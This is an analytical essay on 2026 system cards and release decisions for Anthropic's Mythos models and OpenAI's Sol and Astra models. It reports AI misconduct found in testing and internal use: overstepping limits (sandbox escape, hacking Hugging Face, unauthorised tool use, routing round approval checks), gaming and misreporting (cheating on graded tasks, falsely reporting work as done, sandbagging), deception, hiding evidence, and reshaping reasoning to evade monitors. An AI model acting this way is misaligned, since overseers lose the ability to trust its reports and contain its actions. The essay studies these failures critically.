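Anthropic explained this with an analogy to a mountaineering guide. A skilled and careful guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers choose their mountain, whereas people affected by AI are more like passengers on an aircraft with AI as its engine. The objection shows that the analogy leaves out who agreed to the extra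 risk, though it doesn't weaken Anthropic's reasoning about how that risk arises.

The separate risk report covered only this danger. Anthropic asked whether the model, with wide access inside an organisation, might tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that made a later disaster more likely. It considered six ways this could happen, including the model weakening safety research, leaving hidden flaws in code for future models to use, and copying itself elsewhere. For each, it judged whether the model would try and whether the company's monitoring and security would stop it. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

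Anthropic argued that the risk was low partly because earlier models had shown no sign of hidden, consistent goals of their own, and it had trained Mythos Preview in broadly similar ways. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was larger. It also argued that the alignment assessment would probably have detected such goals. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, has examined that claim on its blog, where a post also argued that such assessments are not yet critical because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, the low-risk conclusion may be sound even though the assessment would not be good enough for a more dangerous model.

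Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It considered them tolerable at this level of capability but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Because only a few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not consider harm from their use of it in the risk report. The "very low" rating therefore applied to the model under restricted access, and Anthropic could not simply have reused it to justify a general release.

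### How Anthropic reached its decision

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic had let staff use versions of earlier models as soon as routine tests looked acceptable, but it held this one back from widespread internal use for a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company. Specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen quick assessments, found no evidence of consistent hostile goals, and recommended going ahead.

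The 24-hour review missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. It did not include enough of the long working sessions in which the serious incidents occurred, and it was too short to be likely to catch rare events. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them. Internal deployment therefore served as a safety test that the formal tests could not replace. It gave Anthropic examples to train against, but also exposed the company's own systems to a model it did not yet understand well.

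Those incidents affected the model's training and the advice to Glasswing members, whom Anthropic urged not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. Anthropic restricted access largely because of the cyber findings. It reasoned that the skills that would help defenders could help attackers just as readily if they were broadly available. It gave defenders the model first in the hope that they could repair important software before other people had similar tools.

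Anthropic chose to limit access to the model on its own initiative, stating in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy required the company only to assess the model and publish its reasoning. Anthropic also judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even after a general release. It could presumably reverse the decision to limit access without breaking the policy.

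Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a danger its policy did not list. Still, the policy was supposed to identify the most serious dangers in advance, and it did not cover the one that led Anthropic to restrict this release. Anthropic has also not published a level of hacking ability that would require it to restrict the next model.

In *joanv's shortform*, a forum post, joanv noted that Anthropic had updated its scaling policy on 24 February, the same day internal use of Mythos Preview began, and asked whether the risk report released with the update should have covered the model. The question is fair because Anthropic describes its risk reports as covering all its models at the time of publication, yet the most capable model discussed in that one was Opus 4.6. The shared date does not prove that Anthropic did anything improper. The published assessment of Mythos Preview came six weeks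 after staff began using it. By then Anthropic had also given earlier versions to some outside pilot users, who reported no serious alignment incidents.

### Corrections after publication

Anthropic revised the card on 8 April. It corrected two model names and renamed its capability index so that readers would not confuse it with the public index it was based on. It also updated findings from Eleos AI Research, which had assessed the model's possible welfare, to match the latest version of that group's report. Finally, it removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview.

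The changes to the risk report on 10 April were more substantial. Anthropic clarified that its staff had tried to fool only one key component of the system that monitors training. The first version could have given readers too much confidence in that system. Anthropic also narrowed some of its statements about future risks to cover only failures similar to those it had seen in Mythos Preview. None of the corrections changed a risk rating or the decision on access. Anthropic listed them at the front of each document, so readers did not have to compare versions to find them.

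### Whether the card was also publicity

A company that declares its product too powerful for the public is also advertising it. Anthropic published the card alongside an announcement with some of the largest technology companies as partners, who could buy the model at a published price. The card's evidence that the model was dangerous was also evidence of its quality for customers who wanted software that could program or find flaws. The card included a section of about 20 pages on the model's personality, with striking and amusing examples of its writing. Anthropic also asked readers to accept some important claims, including the thousands of zero-days, before most readers could check them.

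In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a review for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) makes the main argument on the other side, that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing the model. The estimate assumes that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model. If it did not, restricting access cost it less than that. Mowshowitz knew of arguments that Anthropic was lying, which he left for another post, but thought it safe to assume that the card's contents were legitimate.

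The card's contents are better evidence than the lost revenue against the idea that Anthropic was just seeking publicity. A company that only wanted attention could have published only the hacking results. Anthropic also described a safety review that missed the worst behaviour, a training error that made the model's reasoning harder to trust, and tests that could no longer support its conclusions. Customers about to connect the model to their own systems had practical reasons to want that information, and some of it might have put them off. The card probably helped sell the model, though the decision to restrict access could still be sincere. Even so, this commercial motive is a reason to give more weight to results that outsiders could reproduce than to those that only Anthropic had seen.

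## Outside tests of Mythos Preview and the card of its successor

Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, tested Mythos Preview before its announcement and published results afterwards. They confirmed that it was a large advance, but both started testing on an early version. Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model to the public with new safeguards and a new model card.

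### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Such tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack in which a model starts from a foothold inside a company network and tries to take it over. AISI estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and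 Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

The network had no defenders and little security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the part that involved ordinary computers.

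In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in three of 10. The first result alone is weak evidence of improvement because, with so few attempts, an equally good checkpoint would beat the earlier one by at least that much about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

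Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities since its launch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives another explanation in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint from the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April, and attributes the Cooling Tower result to the stronger one. If that is right, the model did not improve after release, and AISI had first tested a weaker model than the one partners were using. AISI did not specify in either post which checkpoint the partners had.

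Anthropic's card mostly described the final version, so anyone who read it alongside AISI's first post was probably reading about two different models with the same name. The three completed attacks were still useful as a minimum measure of capability. The failure on Cooling Tower did not set an upper limit, and a utility company reassured by it would have been wrong for about a month.

The mix-up also affected the debate about whether Anthropic needed to restrict the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, completed The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts, as often as the first Mythos checkpoint. Epoch AI agreed that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. But it estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and the partners' version about seven (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). Anthropic could have prevented much of this confusion by listing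 in its card which checkpoint each outside group had tested and including scores for all the checkpoints on a few of the same tests.

### METR's time horizon

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" is slightly misleading, since the interval extends well below 16 hours. The figure marks the limit of METR's tests. On 8 May, METR added the model to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labelled it "early", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

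The problem is that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a skilled person 16 hours or more. METR runs each task six times, but repeated runs add less information than new tasks would, because a model often passes or fails the same task every time. For example, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon and always failed on another third.

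An invented example shows how much one task can matter. Suppose that METR had only five tasks, each of 20 hours, and that b in the formula for the success curve is 1. The horizon is then

h = 20 × p / (1 − p),

where p is the share of tasks the model solves. A model that solves three of the five has a horizon of 30 hours, and one that solves four has a horizon of 80 hours. METR's real estimate is steadier because it also uses the shorter tasks. But a model that solves nearly all of those gives METR little information about where it would begin to fail.

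AISI had similar difficulty with its own cyber time horizon. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Both organisations could therefore show that the model was at least very capable, but neither could put a useful upper limit on its abilities.

| Test | When the testers had access | Version tested | When the result became public |
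|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, first network tests | Before release; exact dates not given | Not specified by AISI; an early checkpoint on Epoch AI's account | After the announcement of 7 April |
| AISI, second network tests | After its first post | A newer checkpoint; on Epoch AI's account, the one partners received on 7 April | 13 May |
| METR, time horizon | A limited period in March | An early version | 8 May |

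None of these results was public before the release. Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, and used their findings in its risk assessment. Early results could therefore have influenced its decision to restrict the model, though its partners could not read them when they signed up.

### Checking the claim about zero-days

Outsiders found it harder to check Anthropic's claim that the model had discovered thousands of unknown flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mozilla said it had fixed 423 security issues in April, a record, according to The Decoder.

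The increase may be due as much to money as to the model, because Anthropic's credits paid for a much larger search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The strongest grounds for doubt came from curl, a heavily audited open-source program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. It seems fair to conclude, as Epoch AI did, that the model was clearly much better at writing attacks but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain.

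### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone on 9 June and restricted access to Mythos 5. One system card covers both models, and Anthropic states in it which one it used for each test. It generally tested Mythos 5 to measure the model's capabilities and Fable 5 to measure what the public would experience.

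Fable 5 has classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and the development of advanced AI models. When a classifier detects one of these subjects in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Programmers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on automatic switching to another model.

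As a result, Fable 5 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5.

This arrangement depends much more on the classifiers than the April one did. Anthropic had kept criminals away from Mythos Preview mainly by choosing its customers. With Fable 5, a criminal can open an account, and a method that gets past the classifiers would give him a model better at hacking than the one Anthropic had withheld two months earlier. Anthropic tested the classifiers internally, through a public bug bounty, and with AISI and other outsiders, and concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It also acknowledged that it had put wide coverage ahead of precision to launch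 sooner, so some users with harmless questions would get the weaker model.

The switch between models makes the card harder to use, because someone who asks Fable 5 a security question may get an answer from Opus 4.8, whose test results are in another card. In its launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they share the same underlying model. That is sensible for most requests, but in the card Anthropic also described Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of two models.

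Within two days, Anthropic changed the safeguard against AI development so that it switched users to an Opus model. On 11 June it rewrote parts of the card because the original description of the product was out of date, although the weights had not changed.

### Repeated tests and new ones

Anthropic repeated many of the April tests, and most showed small gains or none.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
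|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Speeding up a program | 399-fold | 431-fold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 42-fold in April, 61-fold when rerun | 70-fold |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 77.2% | 85.3% |
| Anthropic's capability index | 158.9 | 161.3 |

The language-model test shows that comparing scores across cards can mislead. Anthropic discovered that it had run the test on different types of processor, which affected the measured speed, so it retested its recent models on one type. Mythos 5's gain over Mythos Preview was then about 14%, whereas comparing its new score with Mythos Preview's score in the April card would have given 64%.

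Anthropic also used the capability index to revisit April's question of whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development. If it had, each new model should be further above the old trend than the one before. Mythos 5 was above it by about as much as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic took as evidence against a compounding acceleration. This is mildly reassuring, but the two models were released only two months apart and the confidence intervals around their scores overlap.

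Anthropic used Claude to search 886 examples of its employees' everyday work with a nearly final version of the model. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, a code change needed two human approvals because an AI had written it. The model tried to record the change under the user's name so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it. Anthropic used such failures as evidence that the model could not replace its researchers, and they are also a warning to customers who let it work unsupervised.

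METR's part in the June card was larger and better timed. Anthropic published an excerpt from METR's assessment on the day of release. METR had tested a pre-release version of the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally beat an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR did not compare it with the version of Mythos Preview that partners had been using, so part of the improvement may have come before Mythos Preview's release.

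METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities either. It believed the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on leading projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to answer confidently. Anthropic accurately described this as consistent with its own conclusion, although METR had relied partly on information from Anthropic.

The most worrying new result was in biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the three teams without specialists produced better plans than all three teams with them. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Because every team had the model, the exercise cannot show precisely how much the model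 contributed, but the results suggest that it can sometimes replace rare expertise.

### Where Anthropic used the April findings

When it published the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic promised to use the findings to inform later releases and their safeguards. The clearest result is Fable 5's cyber classifier, which blocks a kind of request that Anthropic had only monitored in April. On its product page, Anthropic says it developed the Fable models to make abilities at the level of Mythos Preview more widely available.

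Another April finding, that "significant help" to expert teams was too loose a threshold for novel weapons, led to a policy change. By June, a model reached the threshold only if it could replace scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, though less clearly than earlier models. It also judged that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which would have been very hard to distinguish from reaching the threshold under the old wording.

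The new definition is clearer, and Anthropic added biology classifiers to Fable 5 even though it had not declared the threshold crossed. Still, Anthropic changed the threshold shortly before a model came out that would probably have crossed the old one. It rated the risk of disaster from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

Anthropic also extended its April report on misalignment, which had assumed restricted access. Public release added the dangers that the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. Anthropic kept its overall risk rating of "very low", partly because it thought the model unlikely to attempt either. It admitted that its tests of how the model would behave in those settings were "very lightweight" and that it could monitor other organisations much less well than itself. For the card's first 16 days, its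 summary mistakenly gave the rating as "low".

Other lessons are harder to follow from one card to the next. The safeguard against AI development came from a risk report Anthropic published in February, before Mythos Preview. A training error like the one that exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to grading affected a small fraction of Mythos 5's training, and it isn't clear whether this happened before or after Anthropic learned from the first case. Unlike the April card, the June card has no section on the 24-hour review. It also has no section on the release decision, although Anthropic wrote in April that it always included one.

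### Suspension and later versions

Public access to Fable 5 lasted three days. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after the US government issued an export-control directive. The card stayed online, so for a time the public could read it but not use the model, the reverse of what had happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the government's approval, Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations.

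The card for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September. Anthropic again released one model with two levels of safeguards and offered the Fable version for general use. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also shares an underlying model and a system card. Anthropic's product page gives no release date for them. Mythos 5.2, which is still restricted, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

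The safeguards seem to affect ordinary users little in some kinds of work. On a test of agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

The Mythos name has also become a less reliable guide to which model is most dangerous. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary product line, scored 67.6% without its safeguards, above Mythos 5.1 (61.7%) but below Mythos 5.2 (76.3%). Anthropic now lets vetted security teams apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well.

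## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's previews of 2026

OpenAI also kept its strongest models from most users for a time in 2026. Between June and November it released three flagship models, two of them to small groups first, and withheld a fourth. It published a system card on the first day of each release, which it had not done for deep research in 2025. By then, however, the tests reported in the cards had become less trustworthy, because the models sometimes cheated in them or recognised them as tests, and the newest could alter the reasoning that monitors read.

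### Two cards for GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6, a family made up of the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Only a limited group could use them at first, under a US government access process that OpenAI accepted as a "short-term step" but did not want to become the norm. The company published a system card with the preview and promised fuller capability results at general release. The general release came on 9 July, with a second card.

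In the preview card, OpenAI treated all three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. None reached High in AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI repeated these ratings in the same words in July. It had said it would keep testing during the preview, but the ratings alone don't show whether the further tests found nothing that affected them or whether 13 days with few users were too short to find anything that would.

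A High rating no longer stops a release, as it would have with o1-preview. By 2026 OpenAI was rating a model's capabilities and then releasing the model if it judged the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The decision now depends much more on how well the safeguards work, which is harder to measure than a model's score on a set of hacking problems.

Most people could read the safety document for GPT-5.6 before they could use the model. During the preview, Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that the card was the best hint of what the new model was like. He concluded from it that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but weaker than Claude Mythos. He also found the card a light read because it left out a lot that Anthropic includes in its cards.

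OpenAI updated the ChatGPT version of Sol on 6 August and published another card, so users did not have to guess, as they did with o1, whether the July results still applied. OpenAI explained in the card that it ran safety tests, such as those for forbidden content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those, and capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit. This division is sensible for a chatbot, but people tend to give agents long, difficult tasks and may well choose higher settings for them. Refusal tests at the lowest setting provide little evidence of how an agent behaves at higher ones.

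### Three time horizons for one model

METR published its assessment of Sol on the day the preview opened, whereas its time horizon for Mythos Preview had appeared a month after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought, and answered METR's questions about risk.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

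METR normally counts such attempts as failures. For Sol it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways, with very different results.

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tests can measure reliably |

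Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

An invented example shows how the same attempts can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours, and it solves three honestly, fails three and cheats in four. If METR counts the four as failures, the success rate is 30%, and the formula used earlier for 20-hour tasks gives a horizon of about 9 hours. If METR leaves them out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 20 hours. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is about 47 hours. The differences grow when the cheating is concentrated in the longest tasks, of which METR has only a few.

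Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, since it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as success gives the model credit for programming it did not do, although breaking into the grading system is itself a skill that should worry testers. Excluding the attempts may leave a set of tasks that is too easy, since a model probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard. In Sol's case, excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

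METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on Sol alone. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and would not fully automate AI research. It based this on an extrapolation of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's own benchmark scores. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it.

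METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report such things, it would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use extensively and with not training the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. But METR warned that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to escape detection.

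OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. An informal agreement limited their review to checking for confidential information, and METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

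### From the Hugging Face breach to a "Critical" rating

In July two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, gained internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to hide what they had done, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026). OpenAI later said it had not traced the attack to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. This delay weakens the reassurance METR had taken from OpenAI's monitoring a few weeks earlier.

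The breach changed what OpenAI reported. The company later admitted that its models had escaped from test environments and entered outside websites and services on several other occasions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* recounts that OpenAI also disclosed more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites. The documents on Operator lacked such accounts of harm in actual use.

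Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI paused some of its work on the model but said it would eventually release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI was more cautious here than with o1-preview, because it treated its inability to rule out the higher rating as a reason to act.

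On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had tested Astra on ExploitBench, which asks models to write programs that exploit known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because a model's training data may contain solutions to old problems, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra was able to run code of its choice in V8 far more often than Sol, and with far fewer tokens. During the test it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. This last result is the most convincing, because Astra could hardly have memorised flaws that were still unknown.

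OpenAI measured the scores using the access it gives approved defenders under Daybreak Blue, not the default version. They are therefore the right evidence for a danger rating, but they don't reliably show what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

### The limited rollout

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to some of its cybersecurity customers on 3 September. Other paying customers were to get access over the next few days, but not people on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

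At launch, the general version could help with defensive cyber tasks such as reviewing code for security. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked advanced functions such as writing exploits. OpenAI planned to give trusted users in the Daybreak programme access to more complex work later. It warned that its security checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including that of defenders. The model was soon generally available to paying customers, while its most dangerous uses remained in something like a restricted preview.

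OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* the same day. Its announcement came out late, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had quietly raised some of the model's scores. According to a disclaimer, the scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result at any reasoning setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that repeating tests under different conditions was quick and good for marketing. They complained that OpenAI did not always properly explain in the system card how it had run the tests.

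Such a maximum can mislead customers, who will use one setting at a time and may not know which one produced the score. The software around a model can affect the score even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model learns to act in unfamiliar environments. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its own standard software.

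### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI described Astra as its best-aligned model. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra, when working as an agent, handled harmful requests more safely than Sol, such as requests for help with fraud or planning a violent attack. It also refused fewer harmless requests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its programming agent Codex, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

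But Astra had also become better at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI gave it more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to modify its reasoning in some way. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI regards a high score as bad. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to hide a plan from a monitor by leaving it out.

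Other tests suggested that this concern was more than theoretical. When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the model's chain of thought, Astra sometimes wrote a much shorter one. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, it wrote none and just used its tools, so a monitor would have had to recognise the attack from the model's actions. OpenAI also found cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Astra could not yet hide its methods consistently on harder problems, but Bensinger reports that it was improving.

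These findings make the lower number of warnings hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitors detect 80% of Sol's violations but only 40% of Astra's. Astra would then set off half as many warnings even if it misbehaved as often. OpenAI's figures don't show that this happened, and some of the improvement is probably real, since Astra also resisted jailbreaks and prompt injection better. Still, METR had warned in June about this combination of fewer visible problems and weaker monitoring. OpenAI said it was looking into other methods, including monitoring a model's internal activity.

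The Hugging Face breach also gave OpenAI a new test of whether an agent stays within its limits when its task is hard or impossible. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Sol, without its production safeguards, overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The difference is large, but its meaning depends on how closely the test resembled Astra's training. A model trained on similar situations may have learned not to overstep in those situations without becoming more obedient elsewhere.

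OpenAI addressed this question on 9 September, six days after the release. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and how its "honeypot" test, which tempts an agent with a forbidden shortcut, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. OpenAI was right to record and date the change, but people who read the card on launch day and connected Astra to their systems that week did not have the caveat.

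Before the release, AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside its authorised scope more often than Sol did in simulated cyber tests. It also found that Astra did this much less often when the instructions stated the limits explicitly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a decision without a card

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but decided against it in late September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model showed more deception in internal tests than earlier models had. The model also used outside tools and services without asking permission.

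Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and preventing it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models. Persistence and exceeding limits might be connected, because an agent that has learned to keep trying will also try things that nobody has authorised. OpenAI said it would look for the root cause, use further training to reward the right behaviour, and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

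The public record of this decision consists largely of Jain's statement and press accounts of the tests. Neither CBS News nor Engadget gives a score or mentions a system card for the model. Because the test results changed a release decision, a short account of them would have shown outsiders what standard OpenAI applied and helped them judge the next model, which OpenAI intended to build on the same base. A missing card is still understandable, since a company has no customers to inform about a product it never sells.

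### The GPT-6.2 card

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. It had paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn and resumed only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

In the system card, OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and said this was the first model at that level that the company was "deploying externally". The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached that level earlier.

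OpenAI based the new rating partly on research tasks. In one, the model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments to find out what went wrong. In another, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy. Mowshowitz quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and calls the improvement on the training task a huge jump. He thinks the tests are insufficient alone but good enough when combined with experience from internal use. According to him, OpenAI also softened the wording about self-improvement on launch day, from roughly "this is coming" to "this might someday happen".

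The rating made internal deployment a larger part of the safety case. OpenAI had used both models inside the company, with controls similar to those for customers. In its threat model, OpenAI described how a research agent could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead staff about an experiment. These actions might cause no immediate harm, but if human reviewers missed them, they could undermine the safety measures for later models. Anthropic had described similar dangers in its risk report on Mythos Preview. OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and evaluation.

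On most alignment tests, especially those with agents, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra and still slightly less honest than GPT-6 Astra. Or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it would not accept in September. Outsiders cannot decide between these explanations without published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra.

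Resistance to jailbreaks also fell during development, and OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse, which Mowshowitz said only partly fixed the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read the chain of thought. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting these results plainly but doubted that it had a plan to fix the monitoring problem. He accepted that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

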